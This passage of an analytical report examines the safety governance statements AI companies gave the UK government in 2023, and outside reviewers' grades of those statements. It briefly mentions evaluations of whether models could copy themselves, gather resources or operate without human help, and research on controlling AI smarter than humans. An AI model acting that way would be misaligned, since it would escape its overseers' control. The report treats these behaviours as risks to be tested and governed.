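Most of these arguments are about defining and measuring culture, so they do not explain why DSIT left out a reporting channel. A company can set one up without defining culture, much as it would set up a scheme for outsiders to report bugs, and can promise in writing not to punish anyone who uses the channel. A rule that testers' bonuses may not depend on the launch date would be just as concrete.

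DSIT included other practices that were still unproven. It suggested exploring watermarks for AI-generated content, while acknowledging that moderately skilled people could easily get around some of them. It also included ideas that researchers and campaigners were still considering. It could easily have included a tentative suggestion about staff concerns on the same basis.

The banking industry's response suggests that companies might not have objected much. WSBI (2014), an association of savings and retail banks, called the draft guidance on risk culture helpful. It thought large international banks already understood the main ideas and were implementing them, though banks still had work to do.

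Barclays had regulators to answer to, but it was still among the banks involved in rigging Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Anthony Salz, who later led a review of the bank's practices, found that a "culture that lacked openness" had contributed to failures to escalate the problem to senior managers, according to Reuters Events. He recommended that Barclays make employees feel that raising issues was "safe and valued".

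An AI company in 2023 had no comparable regulator for the safety of its models, so its employees were often the only people who could know that it had ignored its own policy. The IAEA said in a later nuclear guide that winning the workforce's commitment to safety was as important as having engineered safeguards and formal systems. DSIT wrote at length about safeguards and systems but hardly mentioned the workforce's commitment.

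DSIT could have filled the most serious gap with one more practice, no longer than the 120 words on governance. It could have suggested that companies give staff a confidential way to raise concerns with the board, promise not to punish those who use it, and report each year how many concerns they receive. This practice would have been voluntary, like everything else in the catalogue. But DSIT meant the catalogue to help people read the companies' policies, and those readers would have known to look for such a practice.

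## What seven companies said about their own governance in October 2023

The UK government seems not to have asked the companies who was in charge of safety. The questions that Amazon apparently copied into its statement are mostly about policies and processes. On responsible capability scaling, officials asked for each company's framework for managing increasingly capable models, including when the company would consider it unsafe to continue or would disclose the risk. They used the word "governance" only in questions about vulnerabilities and misuse, where they asked how a company would fix or report a problem, and how quickly. None of the questions mentions a board of directors, a responsible individual or an employee with a concern. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay critical of the requests, also calls independent risk assessments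 "glaringly missing".

Companies were free to describe these arrangements anyway, and a few did so at length. Microsoft wrote 24 pages. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its answer under the heading where DSIT placed governance, is about one page long. Meta's *AI safety policies for safety summit* is mostly a guide to documents about Llama 2, a language model that developers could download.

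The six companies that had published by 27 October gave the answers below. Anthropic's column covers only its answer on scaling.

| Question | Amazon | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the safety policy? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Is anyone named as accountable? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Two executives named as co-chairs of a council | Two scientists named as leaders of a research team |
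| Who can stop a release? | Not stated, but significant security risks block a launch | Not stated, but missing safeguards require a delay | A council makes recommendations; who decides is not stated | Not stated | A joint board with OpenAI | A joint board with Microsoft |
| Are the assessors separate from the builders? | Partly: some testers are independent of the product team | Not stated | Partly: a dedicated team assesses risks with the developers | Not stated | Yes, for the AI Red Team | Not stated; a dedicated team was being set up |
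| What is the part of the board of directors? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can staff raise concerns? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who outside the company checks? | Hired testers and security assessors | Not stated | Outside model testers | Outside model testers | Outside model testers, in some cases | Outside model testers and security auditors |

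### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

The Deployment Safety Board, a review committee that Microsoft and OpenAI ran together, came closest to a veto over releases. Microsoft said the board's procedures dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds above which a model needed a review before its first release or its later use in a product. For each review, staff prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. The file covered adversarial testing and, where appropriate, third-party evaluations. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was the first model to meet the threshold for review.

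Microsoft described the board's role as reviewing releases, while OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models" above the threshold. A board that approves releases can presumably refuse them, whereas one that reviews them may only be able to comment.

Neither company disclosed who sat on the board, how it reached decisions or what happened if they disagreed. Both had a commercial interest in launching GPT-4, which Microsoft used in its Bing Chat search assistant and offered through its cloud service. The board was probably better at restraining an overeager product team than at resisting an interest both companies shared.

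OpenAI also acknowledged that the board dealt with deployment but not with earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a certain size or capability. The tester who found a dangerous fraud result a week before launch could have sent it to the board if the model was above the threshold. If she had found it halfway through training, the board might not have considered it until much later.

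### OpenAI's unfinished policy

OpenAI was still writing a new policy to cover the earlier stages. Microsoft called it the "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy", but its name is the Preparedness Framework in the archived text of OpenAI's statement and "Responsible Development Policy" in an archived copy of the reply from Microsoft (2023). OpenAI probably changed the name after Microsoft wrote its reply. OpenAI avoided the word "scaling" because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much larger.

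OpenAI promised "a governance structure for accountability and oversight across the development process". It did not say who would be accountable or who would oversee them. It gave more detail about the risks it planned to track, which included cyber attacks, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and models acting autonomously. A new Preparedness team would lead this work and do the research and monitoring. OpenAI also intended to use the "valuable lessons" of the joint board's review of GPT-4, but did not describe them.

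The only people OpenAI named were Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They led Superalignment, a research team that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI planned to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023, a promise precise enough for someone with access to the company's records to check. OpenAI made Sutskever and Leike responsible for a research goal but named nobody as responsible for releasing a model.

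Microsoft also relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy. It told readers to take the two companies' replies together for a comprehensive account of the practices that applied to OpenAI's models. OpenAI was developing those models on Microsoft's supercomputers, so Microsoft was well placed to set conditions. Microsoft wrote that it collaborated closely with OpenAI during development, but it did not claim any power to halt a training run. OpenAI's reply did not supply the missing rules either, but described what the policy was going to contain.

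### Microsoft's own committees

Microsoft reported that after the joint board's review, it separately reviewed the model inside one of its own products, where staff could add safeguards and measure their effect.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chaired its senior committee, the Responsible AI Council. They met with "accountable leaders" and teams from research, engineering and policy to deal with difficult questions. Below the council, each product group had staff called Responsible AI Division Leads or Champs, who worked with a corporate vice president and a central Office of Responsible AI to improve the group's practices.

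Microsoft gave the fullest account of internal governance in any of the statements, and came nearest to naming who was accountable. Smith and Scott were identifiable and very senior, but Microsoft did not say that their council approved releases, or which leader was accountable for which decision. If Bing Chat had caused serious harm, an outsider could not have told from the statement whether to question Smith, Scott or one of the vice presidents.

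Microsoft organised its reply around four tasks from a risk management framework by the US standards agency NIST: map, measure, manage and govern. Its longest example, the launch of Bing Chat, has entries for mapping, measuring and managing risks, and includes details as small as the limit on how many replies a user could exchange with the chatbot in one session. It has no entry for governing, and so leaves out who decided that the product was ready.

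Microsoft was clearer about testing, saying that its AI Red Team, which dates from 2018, was independent of the groups that built models and products. That is a stronger separation than DSIT asked for. In October 2023, the company was still setting up processes to ensure that the team consistently tested every generative AI product classed as high risk.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind described two councils in its reply. Its parent company, Google, had a Responsible AI Council, where senior executives considered new and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. Google DeepMind had its own Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders from different teams. This second council had met regularly for more than five years, so it was older than Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board.

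The second council worked from a written assessment. When researchers proposed to build or update a model, a Responsible Development and Innovation team considered whether it raised ethical or safety risks. If it did, the team and the developers completed a standard Ethics and Safety Assessment and updated it as the model developed. The council used the assessment and test results to recommend whether the project should continue and on what conditions.

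Because the council considered further development as well as deployment, it could object before a model was finished. But it made "recommendations", and Google DeepMind did not say who received them or whether that person could ignore them. At this company, the tester's fraud result would probably have reached a group of senior people, but someone who was not at their meeting might still have approved the launch.

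The reply names no members of either council. On a later web page, *Responsibility & Safety*, Google DeepMind described the Responsibility and Safety Council as an "internal review group" co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility.

Google DeepMind was exploring a stricter system for future models. Each model would receive a risk category before training, based on how well similar models had performed, with some margin for error. During training, staff would check that the model was not becoming much more capable than predicted. After training, the safeguards for its category would apply, and a team that wanted to relax them could submit the model to an expert committee.

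An advantage of this design is that the safeguards would stay in place while people argued. A team in a hurry would have to persuade the committee, whereas under many review systems a worried colleague has to persuade the team. But if the initial category were set too low, the model would start with too few safeguards, and the company did not say who would set the category or appoint the committee. Google DeepMind thought current models were unlikely to need any of this.

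The company was unusually frank about thresholds, writing that deciding what level of performance counts as safe enough is a normative decision, which "needs to be taken in a legitimate way". This is reasonable, since most of the people a model puts at risk did not build it. The company did not suggest who could legitimately make the decision, and DSIT's catalogue mostly left the choice to the companies.

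### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made the firmest promise to pause. It had published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, about two weeks before it wrote to the government. In its answer on scaling, it committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their deployment, whenever it could not follow the safety procedures required for their level of risk. It counted any broad increase in capability as scaling, including one from better algorithms. The promise therefore covered training, which the joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI did not cover.

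The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Models with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as one that only plays chess |
| ASL-2 | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful, for example because a search engine would do as well |
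| ASL-3 | Models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that show low-level autonomous abilities |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined |

The system depends heavily on who assigns a model's level. Anthropic wrote that current models, including its own Claude, "appear to be ASL-2", but did not say who had made that judgement. Higher levels require stricter demonstrations of safety, so whoever accepts or rejects those demonstrations would also have considerable power. Anthropic did not say who that would be.

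Anthropic argued that its system gives the company a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because solving them allows it to resume scaling. Few other passages in the statements deal with commercial pressure, which DSIT had largely left out of the catalogue. But the same pressure gives staff a reason to decide that a problem is solved when it is not. The incentive works well only if the people who judge the safeguards have little to gain from resuming.

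Anthropic described its policy as "a series of technical and organizational protocols", but its reply summarises the safety levels and includes almost nothing about the organisation. It leaves out who may approve changes to the policy, what the board does and how an employee would report a breach. Because the reply refers readers to the policy for the full terms, these omissions are weak evidence about how Anthropic governed itself.

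Anthropic also noted, on the page introducing its nine answers, that it was a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider a stated public benefit as well as its shareholders' profits. This status gives the directors more freedom to accept a costly delay, but it does not ensure that they would hear in time about a problem that called for one.

### Amazon, Meta and Inflection

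Amazon supplied no scaling policy, although the government would have accepted a draft, and gave no conditions under which it would stop. It replied that the science was still evolving, and that researchers first needed a shared definition of a "capability" and a better understanding of how capabilities relate to risk. Amazon had compared its Titan models with a baseline, such as what a malicious person could do with the internet alone, and concluded that the models posed no added safety risk.

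Amazon's rules for computer security were much stricter. Before it could launch a new product or major feature, the company had to carry out a security review, have testers try to break in, and deal with every significant security risk it found. A second engineer had to inspect and approve code before it could be added, but Amazon mentioned no similar requirement for a second person to approve a model's release.

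The difference would matter to the tester in the fraud example. If she had found that hackers could steal customers' data through the model, Amazon's rule would have blocked the launch until somebody fixed the problem. But she found that the model was good at persuading people to hand over their money. A security review might not count that danger, because it comes from the model working well.

Meta described extensive testing but said almost nothing about how it made decisions. It had employees, contractors and outside firms attack Llama 2, and it tested the model specifically on nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It called the findings on weapons "marginal" and said it had mitigated them, but it did not report who had reviewed that conclusion.

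The omission is more serious for Meta than for the others, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta accepted that not every model is suitable for an open licence, and wrote that it released models this way "where appropriate". Somebody at the company must have judged that an open licence was appropriate for Llama 2, but the statement does not identify a person, a committee or a test. The formal internal process it does describe is a mandatory privacy review of each dataset used to train Llama 2. On frontier models, Meta relied heavily on the White House commitments and repeated the same passage about them four times.

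In its statement, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety*, Inflection encouraged research on the risks of AI and common standards for identifying AI-generated content, neither of which concerns how a company governs itself.

### Uncertainty, security and staff

DSIT had asked for a culture that takes uncertainty seriously, and Google DeepMind came closest to describing one. It warned that nobody should rely on evaluations as a failsafe and listed several reasons, including the danger that developers would aim for a good score instead of a safe model. It wrote that it was "restrained and cautious" where evidence was scarce. OpenAI admitted that it could not predict every way people would abuse its models, however long it tested them. This is the right attitude, but a company can express it without changing when it launches its models.

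Amazon used the word "culture" about security, which it wanted to be a shared responsibility for everyone who develops and deploys its services, much as DSIT had asked. Amazon wrote less carefully about the safety of Titan itself. It called measuring capabilities "an evolving science" but reported three sentences later that its models added no risk.

Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI described measures against insider threats. Google had a dedicated team for these threats, and Amazon's investigators included former law enforcement officers. Meta ran programmes to detect insider threats, Microsoft monitored for them, and OpenAI was investing in safeguards. None of the five described a way for an employee to report that a model was unsafe, promised to protect anyone who did, or mentioned pay or promotion that depended on safety.

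Like DSIT, the companies treated outsiders more generously. Microsoft offered up to $15,000 to people who found flaws in its AI products, beginning with Bing. OpenAI paid between $200 and $20,000 for reports of security flaws. Meta published four addresses for complaints about Llama 2, one for each kind of problem. Google DeepMind suggested that bounties could also reward people who found that a model would help make a biological weapon.

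The companies may well have had internal channels that they did not mention, since nobody had asked about them. Some involved staff in other ways. Google's ethics reviewers consulted its employee resource groups to understand the cultural context of a new technology, and Microsoft's Champs worked inside the product groups, where they could hear about problems early. But these people gave advice as part of an official process, while a confidential channel is most useful to people who were left out of that process or failed to persuade others in it.

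### What outsiders could check

The companies involved outsiders mostly to test their models. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave the Alignment Research Center early access to see whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The center found early versions ineffective at this. Meta submitted Llama 2 to a hacking convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people attacked models from several companies. Google DeepMind was giving selected researchers access to one of its leading models. Microsoft was preparing to commission independent tests of any new, highly capable model it trained itself.

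These tests can show that a model is dangerous, but not what the company did with the result. OpenAI reported the center's findings without suggesting that the center could have delayed GPT-4 or that anyone had promised to act on a worse result.

Security audits are closer to the verification DSIT wanted, because an auditor checks whether a company's controls exist and work. OpenAI had outside auditors examine its security programme under a common industry standard, and let customers see the reports. Amazon had several independent assessors validate its security controls. Neither company described a similar audit of its decisions about releasing models. The security audits show that companies could tolerate outside inspection of their internal procedures, at least when customers expected it.

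Microsoft promised an annual report on how it managed AI, including how its governance systems worked. This would give outsiders more information, but Microsoft would be reporting on itself. It also supported a licensing regime, which would go further by letting a regulator assess the companies' practices regularly and act quickly on what it learned, but governments would first have had to create the regulator. Google DeepMind supported an "ecosystem of assurance and certification", which also did not yet exist.

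### Existing bodies and promises

The statements describe committees, teams and plans in the same confident tone, so readers can easily lose track of which ones existed in October 2023. For example, three statements describe the same project differently. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July, and its members wanted a confidential way to tell each other about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it had initiated a working group to create the mechanism, and someone who read only that statement might have thought the mechanism was nearly ready. Microsoft wrote that it was collaborating to "scope" a process, and Google DeepMind wrote that members had begun to scope a "possible" one.

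The bodies already at work included the joint Deployment Safety Board, Microsoft's council and AI Red Team, and the two councils at Google and Google DeepMind. As far as the statements show, all their members were company insiders. The best evidence about such a body is its record, but the companies disclosed very little of it. Google DeepMind credited its council with helping to prompt new safeguards such as SynthID, a tool for watermarking AI-generated images. But Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave no example of a model that one of these bodies had delayed or refused. Perhaps no model had warranted it, but a committee that has approved every model may also be unable to refuse one.

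Other arrangements were promises. OpenAI's governance structure did not exist yet, and Google DeepMind was only exploring its expert committee. Meta said it "will limit" access to unreleased frontier model weights to staff who needed them. Microsoft had not yet published its first annual report. Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Anyone could see whether Microsoft's report came out, but few people outside Google DeepMind would know if it quietly abandoned the committee.

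Anthropic's commitment to pause is harder to classify. It was already in force, but it required no drastic action until a model became too capable for the safeguards in place. Anthropic said that its current models were at the policy's second level and that it had not yet defined the fourth. By October 2023, the company had therefore given up little to keep the commitment, and nobody could know how it would act when a pause meant losing customers to a rival.

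## How outside reviewers judged the statements

Outsiders began grading the company statements within days of the catalogue's publication. A group of 15 researchers scored six of the statements against all 42 practices, and an essayist who wanted AI development to stop criticised both the companies' answers and the government's requests. The following March, a think tank compared Anthropic's scaling policy with the government's advice. These reviewers wrote much more about thresholds, testing and security than about who inside a company could stop a launch.

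### Six scores out of 84

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published their review through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The group included AI academics, forecasters, and specialists in regulation and language model security. For each practice, a company received 2 points if its statement met the practice, 1 if it might have met it, and 0 if it did not. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score. The group then converted each company's total, out of a possible 84 points, into a percentage and a letter grade.

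The table gives the published percentages, with the points and grades they imply.

| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Scaling: policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Scaling: relied on OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Scaling: policy not yet published |
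| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security of model weights, and misuse |

The group did not score Inflection, which published its statement later than the others.

Some of the score differences are too small to matter. OpenAI finished one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and would have tied with them if the reviewers had changed one practice from "maybe" to "meets". The 20-point gap between Anthropic and Amazon is much harder to attribute to variation in reviewers' judgment.

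### How little governance counted

Governance was one of 42 practices, so it was worth 2 of the 84 points. A company with no governance could have scored 82 points, or 97.6%, and received an A. The governance practice covered board sign-off, named accountability, separated roles and external verification, but it was worth the same as exploring databases of AI-generated content. The eight security practices were worth 16 points in total.

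The careless company in the fraud example released its model without the required filter. If reviewers gave it no points for governance, for preparing to withdraw a model, for sharing its risk assessments with government, or for any of the three practices on model reporting, it would lose 12 points. With perfect paperwork on the other 36 practices, it would still score 86%, ahead of Anthropic.

Readers cannot infer a company's governance from its total score. Giving any of the six companies full marks or no marks for governance would have changed its percentage by at most 2.4 points. If the reviewers had left governance out, only the order of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI could have changed.

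The group's written comments give no company's score on the governance practice and never mention a board of directors or an accountable individual. The scores for each practice are in a separate spreadsheet, where readers can also enter their own scores and see how the totals change. A company's governance score would still be hard to interpret, because it combines several arrangements. A company with a powerful release board but no outside audit might receive the same 1 point as a company with an outside audit but no accountable individual.

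The reviewers had reasonable grounds for weighting the practices equally. The government had said that its processes were not listed in order of importance, and the reviewers had only a few days, which they could easily have spent debating which practices mattered most. Averaging the scores for the nine headings instead would have given governance even less weight (1.6% of the total), because it is one of seven practices under one of those headings.

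A minimum requirement would be a better way to grade governance. Reviewers could have refused an A or a B to any company that did not say who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, however good the rest of its statement was.

### Evidence under other headings

The scores under responsible capability scaling, the heading that contains governance, are a poor substitute for scores on governance itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues praised Anthropic as the only company that had published a scaling policy, and marked down Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI mainly because they had not. They wanted to know whether OpenAI would set thresholds in advance, add safeguards at each one and prepare to pause. These complaints are fair, but none is about who makes the decisions. Microsoft lost most of its points under this heading even though it had described its internal committees more fully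 than any other company.

The reviewers' comments on other practices are more useful. No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data, and none did particularly well at sharing information with government. Amazon lost points for not committing to third-party audits. The reviewers called Microsoft's security excellent but wanted more use of multi-party authorisation, which requires several people to approve an action such as opening the file of model weights. This guards against theft by separating roles, as DSIT wanted companies to do in risk management.

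All six companies met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety". The reviewers suspected that DSIT had written it too broadly and suggested tightening it in future editions. The same criticism could apply to the governance practice, because a company that mentions a committee has arguably provided some "internal checks and balances", and a reviewer would find it difficult to give that company a zero.

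### Anthropic's policy in detail

Anderson-Samways and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined one company, Anthropic, much more closely. They compared its full Responsible Scaling Policy, not just its short answer to the government, with the parts of DSIT's advice on scaling that they considered essential. They gave no scores, but called the policy "a compelling and brave first step" and wanted other companies to copy its commitment to pause. However, they found the policy weak on outside checks.

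Anthropic had said that external audits should support its safety measures once a model reached ASL-4, the fourth of its safety levels. At ASL-3, where a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse, the company planned to design tests for biological, cyber and similar risks with outside experts, but it did not commit to letting outsiders verify the results. The researchers wanted audits to begin at ASL-3, because a mistake by the company at that level could already kill people.

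The delay also meant that an auditor would arrive only after Anthropic itself had judged a model dangerous enough to reach ASL-4. That judgement most needed outside checking, and as of March 2024 Anthropic had published only tentative ideas of what ASL-4 would mean.

The researchers found even less about informing governments. Anthropic's policy mentioned government in only one scenario, an extreme emergency in which, for example, a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic could imagine loosening its own restrictions to help, after consulting the authorities. It did not promise to tell governments when one of its models crossed a threshold. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted it to do so at ASL-3 or ASL-4, because a company cannot deal with some kinds of catastrophic misuse without a government's help.

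### Thresholds an outsider could check

Outside verification also depends on how a company words its thresholds. DSIT had asked for observations specific enough that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. Anderson-Samways and colleagues thought Anthropic's thresholds for misuse were too vague for that. Two experts could disagree about whether the same test results showed a "significant increase" in risk, so an auditor could confirm that the company had made a judgement but not that the judgement was right.

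Anthropic had been more precise in testing its Claude 3 models. A model would reach the ASL-3 boundary for operating and copying itself without human help if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, where passing meant succeeding at least one time in ten. An auditor could check the result by rerunning the tasks. The researchers still objected that nobody could say how much danger to the public a score of 50% represented.

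They suggested borrowing limits from industries where an accident could kill many people. In a survey they cited, the highest tolerable chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the 1 in 10,000 limit in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter. The Czech Republic used the 1 in 10 billion limit for hazardous facilities.

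By that standard, Anthropic's tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse looked very permissive. A model would reach it when AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. The researchers took this to mean that the risk from AI equalled the risk from everything else. They cited an estimate that a bioweapons disaster on this scale had a more than 1% chance of happening each year without AI. An equal risk from AI would be more than 100 times the British limit of 1991. The threshold would also move with the existing risk. If advances in ordinary biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI would have to reach 10% before the extra safeguards applied. A less scrupulous company could choose whichever estimate of the existing risk suited it.

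The weakness of the proposal is that no one can measure a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe the way engineers estimate a valve's failure rate. The researchers acknowledged this, called their figures very tentative and recommended using descriptive thresholds as well. Their more practical suggestion was that a government or industry body should eventually set standard thresholds, which a company's directors could not raise a few days before a launch. DSIT had suggested only that companies consult outsiders, including governments, when setting their own.

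### What the study did not examine

Anderson-Samways and colleagues kept only the verification part of the governance practice, so they did not report whether Anthropic's policy provided for board sign-off, named accountability or separated roles. The four researchers had only 24 votes between them to choose among 27 recommendations. The eight they kept received at least 16 votes, which left at most eight for the other 19, so at least 11 recommendations received none.

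The most detailed of these comparisons still leaves a gap on governance, because it covers what should happen when a model crosses a threshold but not who inside the company has the authority to decide that it has.

### Whether independent risk assessment was missing

Nate Soares judged the whole exercise much more harshly. With input from a second reader, Matthew Gray, he wrote MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), the essay that called independent risk assessments "glaringly missing". MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans. Soares thought any technical progress towards such AI carried an unacceptable risk, and he wanted an indefinite pause.

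Taken literally, Soares's complaint does not fit the catalogue, but he was commenting on its nine headings and their one-line descriptions, which mention no independent assessor. In the full text, the UK government devoted a whole practice to independent evaluators, who would be able to retrain a model, compare it with related models and inspect the filters and other software around it. It also suggested outside audits of training data and, in the governance practice, external verification.

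He also proposed a panel of independent actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, to estimate how much danger each company creates. Their role would differ from that of an evaluator or an auditor.

| Outside check | What the outsider examines | What DSIT suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What a model can do, and whether its safeguards work | Detailed advice on independence, time and access |
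| Data audit | Whether the training data could make a model more dangerous | A separate practice |
| Verification of the policy | Whether the company does what it promised | One sentence, and a mention of "independent audits" in a summary |
| Independent risk assessment | How much danger the company creates overall, and whether it should continue | Nothing |

Soares was right about the last row. In the catalogue, companies assess their own risks, using sources that include outside experts and test results. DSIT also wanted companies to consider a model's potential benefits in those assessments, while Soares wanted actuaries to consider the risks separately. Separating them has a clear advantage, because a company that weighs both together will receive much of the benefit as revenue, while most of the people exposed to the risk are outside the company.

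The actuaries would have a hard job because they normally work from records of past losses, and none exist for AI catastrophes. Two panels could easily produce estimates thousands of times apart. Soares wanted actuaries capable of appreciating the risk of human extinction, but experts disagree sharply about that risk, so whoever appointed the panel would largely determine its estimate. Still, even a rough outside estimate might be useful, because a company with a much lower one would have to explain the difference.

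### Documents and conduct

All of these reviewers judged what companies had written, though Soares thought written answers mattered much less than companies' "actual behavior on the ground". Gray made a similar point about bug bounties. He doubted that the difference between Microsoft's and OpenAI's maximum payments was meaningful, and a company that named no figure might have been paying more or less than either. He thought a serious evaluation would have to look at each company's record and other statements.

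Their rankings depended heavily on wording. Soares first placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind, but reversed the order after Gray pointed out that Google DeepMind had acknowledged that a model might help someone build a biological weapon, while Microsoft never mentioned biological risks or catastrophes. Google DeepMind may well have been the more careful company, but the reversal was based on a phrase in a letter.

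The two men and the Leverhulme group agreed on much of the order. All three rankings put Anthropic first or tied with OpenAI, Amazon fifth and Meta last. The agreement is less impressive because the MIRI writers knew of the earlier ranking and everyone was reading the same documents. The reviewers also disagreed about what the grades meant. The Leverhulme group gave Anthropic a B, while Soares would have given every company an F.

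Companies that write fully and clearly tend to do better when reviewers score documents. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted that Amazon's answers were short. They also thought Anthropic had said little about its training data because it misread the request about data controls as referring only to its users' data. The four data practices were worth 8 points. If Anthropic lost all 8 because of the misunderstanding, a correct reading could have raised its score to 92%, an A, without any change in how it built its models.

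The reviewers had few alternatives, because they had no right to enter a company or question its staff. They could have tested some promises from outside, for example by reporting a harmless flaw to one of Meta's published addresses and timing the reply. Governance is harder to test this way, because an outsider's email would not reveal whether a head of risk is free to contradict the head of product.

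Published documents are more useful for finding gaps than for checking what companies do in practice. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers could tell from companies' newer, fuller frameworks that some still lacked "clear decision authority". But if a framework names a decision-maker, readers cannot tell from it whether that person has ever said no.

### An optional list as a standard

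Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues described the 42 practices as best practices that companies "should be following". The UK government had offered them more cautiously, as a "potential menu". It recommended no particular combination and thought companies were best placed to decide which ones applied to them. The government said in its press release that best practices for frontier AI safety "have not yet been established".

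The misuse section may have lowered Meta's grade from an E to an F. DSIT wrote the section's six practices for companies that keep a model on their own servers and let customers send it questions. It acknowledged that many of these methods were unavailable to a company that publishes its model weights, as Meta did. The six practices were worth 12 points. If Meta received none of them, its 40 points came from the other 72, and it would have scored 56% without the section. But Meta chose to release its weights, so the reviewers had good reason to count the safeguards it gave up.

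The government wanted people to compare the companies, and it hoped the catalogue would help them understand "what good policy might look like". But expressing that comparison as a percentage makes every omission look like a failure. A company that had considered a practice and rejected it for a sound reason would have received the same zero as a company that had never thought about it.

After the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* (2023) that society could not rely on voluntary self-regulation for such a powerful technology. He wanted regulators who could intervene at every stage of development, as they do with new medicines. To make the list of practices binding, a regulator would first have to rewrite much of it, because "robust and meaningful accountability mechanisms" is too vague a requirement to enforce.

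### Answers to a different question

The companies replied to the government's nine headings, not to the list of 42 practices. A zero in the Leverhulme review could therefore mean that a company did not follow a practice, followed it but did not mention it, or misunderstood the request. This uncertainty is greatest for governance, which the request barely covered.

The study by Anderson-Samways and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it examined a company's full policy, which is a fairer guide to the company's rules than a one-page summary. But that policy also predated the catalogue, so its omissions were not refusals of DSIT's advice. The omissions were somewhat more significant by March 2024, because the company had then had more than four months to read the catalogue and revise its policy.

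The government or the reviewers could have removed much of the doubt with a follow-up letter asking each company to mark each of the 42 practices as in place, planned or rejected, with a sentence of explanation. Companies could still have exaggerated, but one that left the item about board sign-off blank would have been declining to answer a direct question.

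## What the UK government did with a voluntary text, 2023 to 2026

The UK government could have sent such a letter at any time, but it could not have forced a company to answer. It told readers not to treat Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety as "government policy that must be enacted". It described this "potential menu" as a snapshot of promising ideas, provided for information only, and encouraged readers to take legal advice before implementing any safety policy.

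Some of this caution was sensible, because an order to adopt all 42 practices would have forced companies to try ideas that might not work. For example, nobody in 2023 knew how to make a watermark that a determined person could not remove. But the disclaimers also covered ordinary practices that any company with a board already knew how to carry out, such as putting a document to a vote.

### Firm verbs and optional examples

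Many of the practices begin with a firm verb such as "introduce", "establish" or "report". In the passages on governance, officials tended to use these verbs for general aims and "may" or "could" for specific arrangements.

| Subject | Worded as an instruction | Worded as a possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Introduce "robust and meaningful" mechanisms | Have the board sign off the scaling policy, and name individuals for key decisions |
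| Risk governance | Provide internal checks and balances | Separate roles within risk management |
| Risk thresholds | Describe them and keep refining them | Publish them, and consult outsiders when setting them |
| Internal governance | Tell government how it works | Update the information every 12 months, and publish it |
| Incidents | Report them, and near misses, to government | Say who was responsible for responding, and how the company could have avoided the incident |
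| Outside evaluators | Ensure that they are independent | Structure the relationship to minimise conflicts of interest |

A company could therefore follow every instruction on accountability without a board vote or a named executive. If its lawyers wrote a memo making "the leadership team" responsible for safety, the company would have introduced an accountability mechanism, but people could argue indefinitely about whether it was robust and meaningful. If the government had written that the board should approve the scaling policy before the next training run, an auditor could have checked compliance by reading the minutes.

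The softer wording suits small start-ups, which cannot divide up roles the way Google can but may find another way to get a second opinion. Britain's corporate governance code allows for such differences by letting listed companies depart from a provision if they explain why. The same approach would have suited the catalogue, because readers could then have distinguished a considered refusal from an oversight.

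### No deadline, supervisor or penalty

The government set no date for companies to adopt any practice in the catalogue and gave no official the job of asking about progress. The catalogue also lacked the compliance checks, reporting requirements and penalties that normally come with an enforceable rule.

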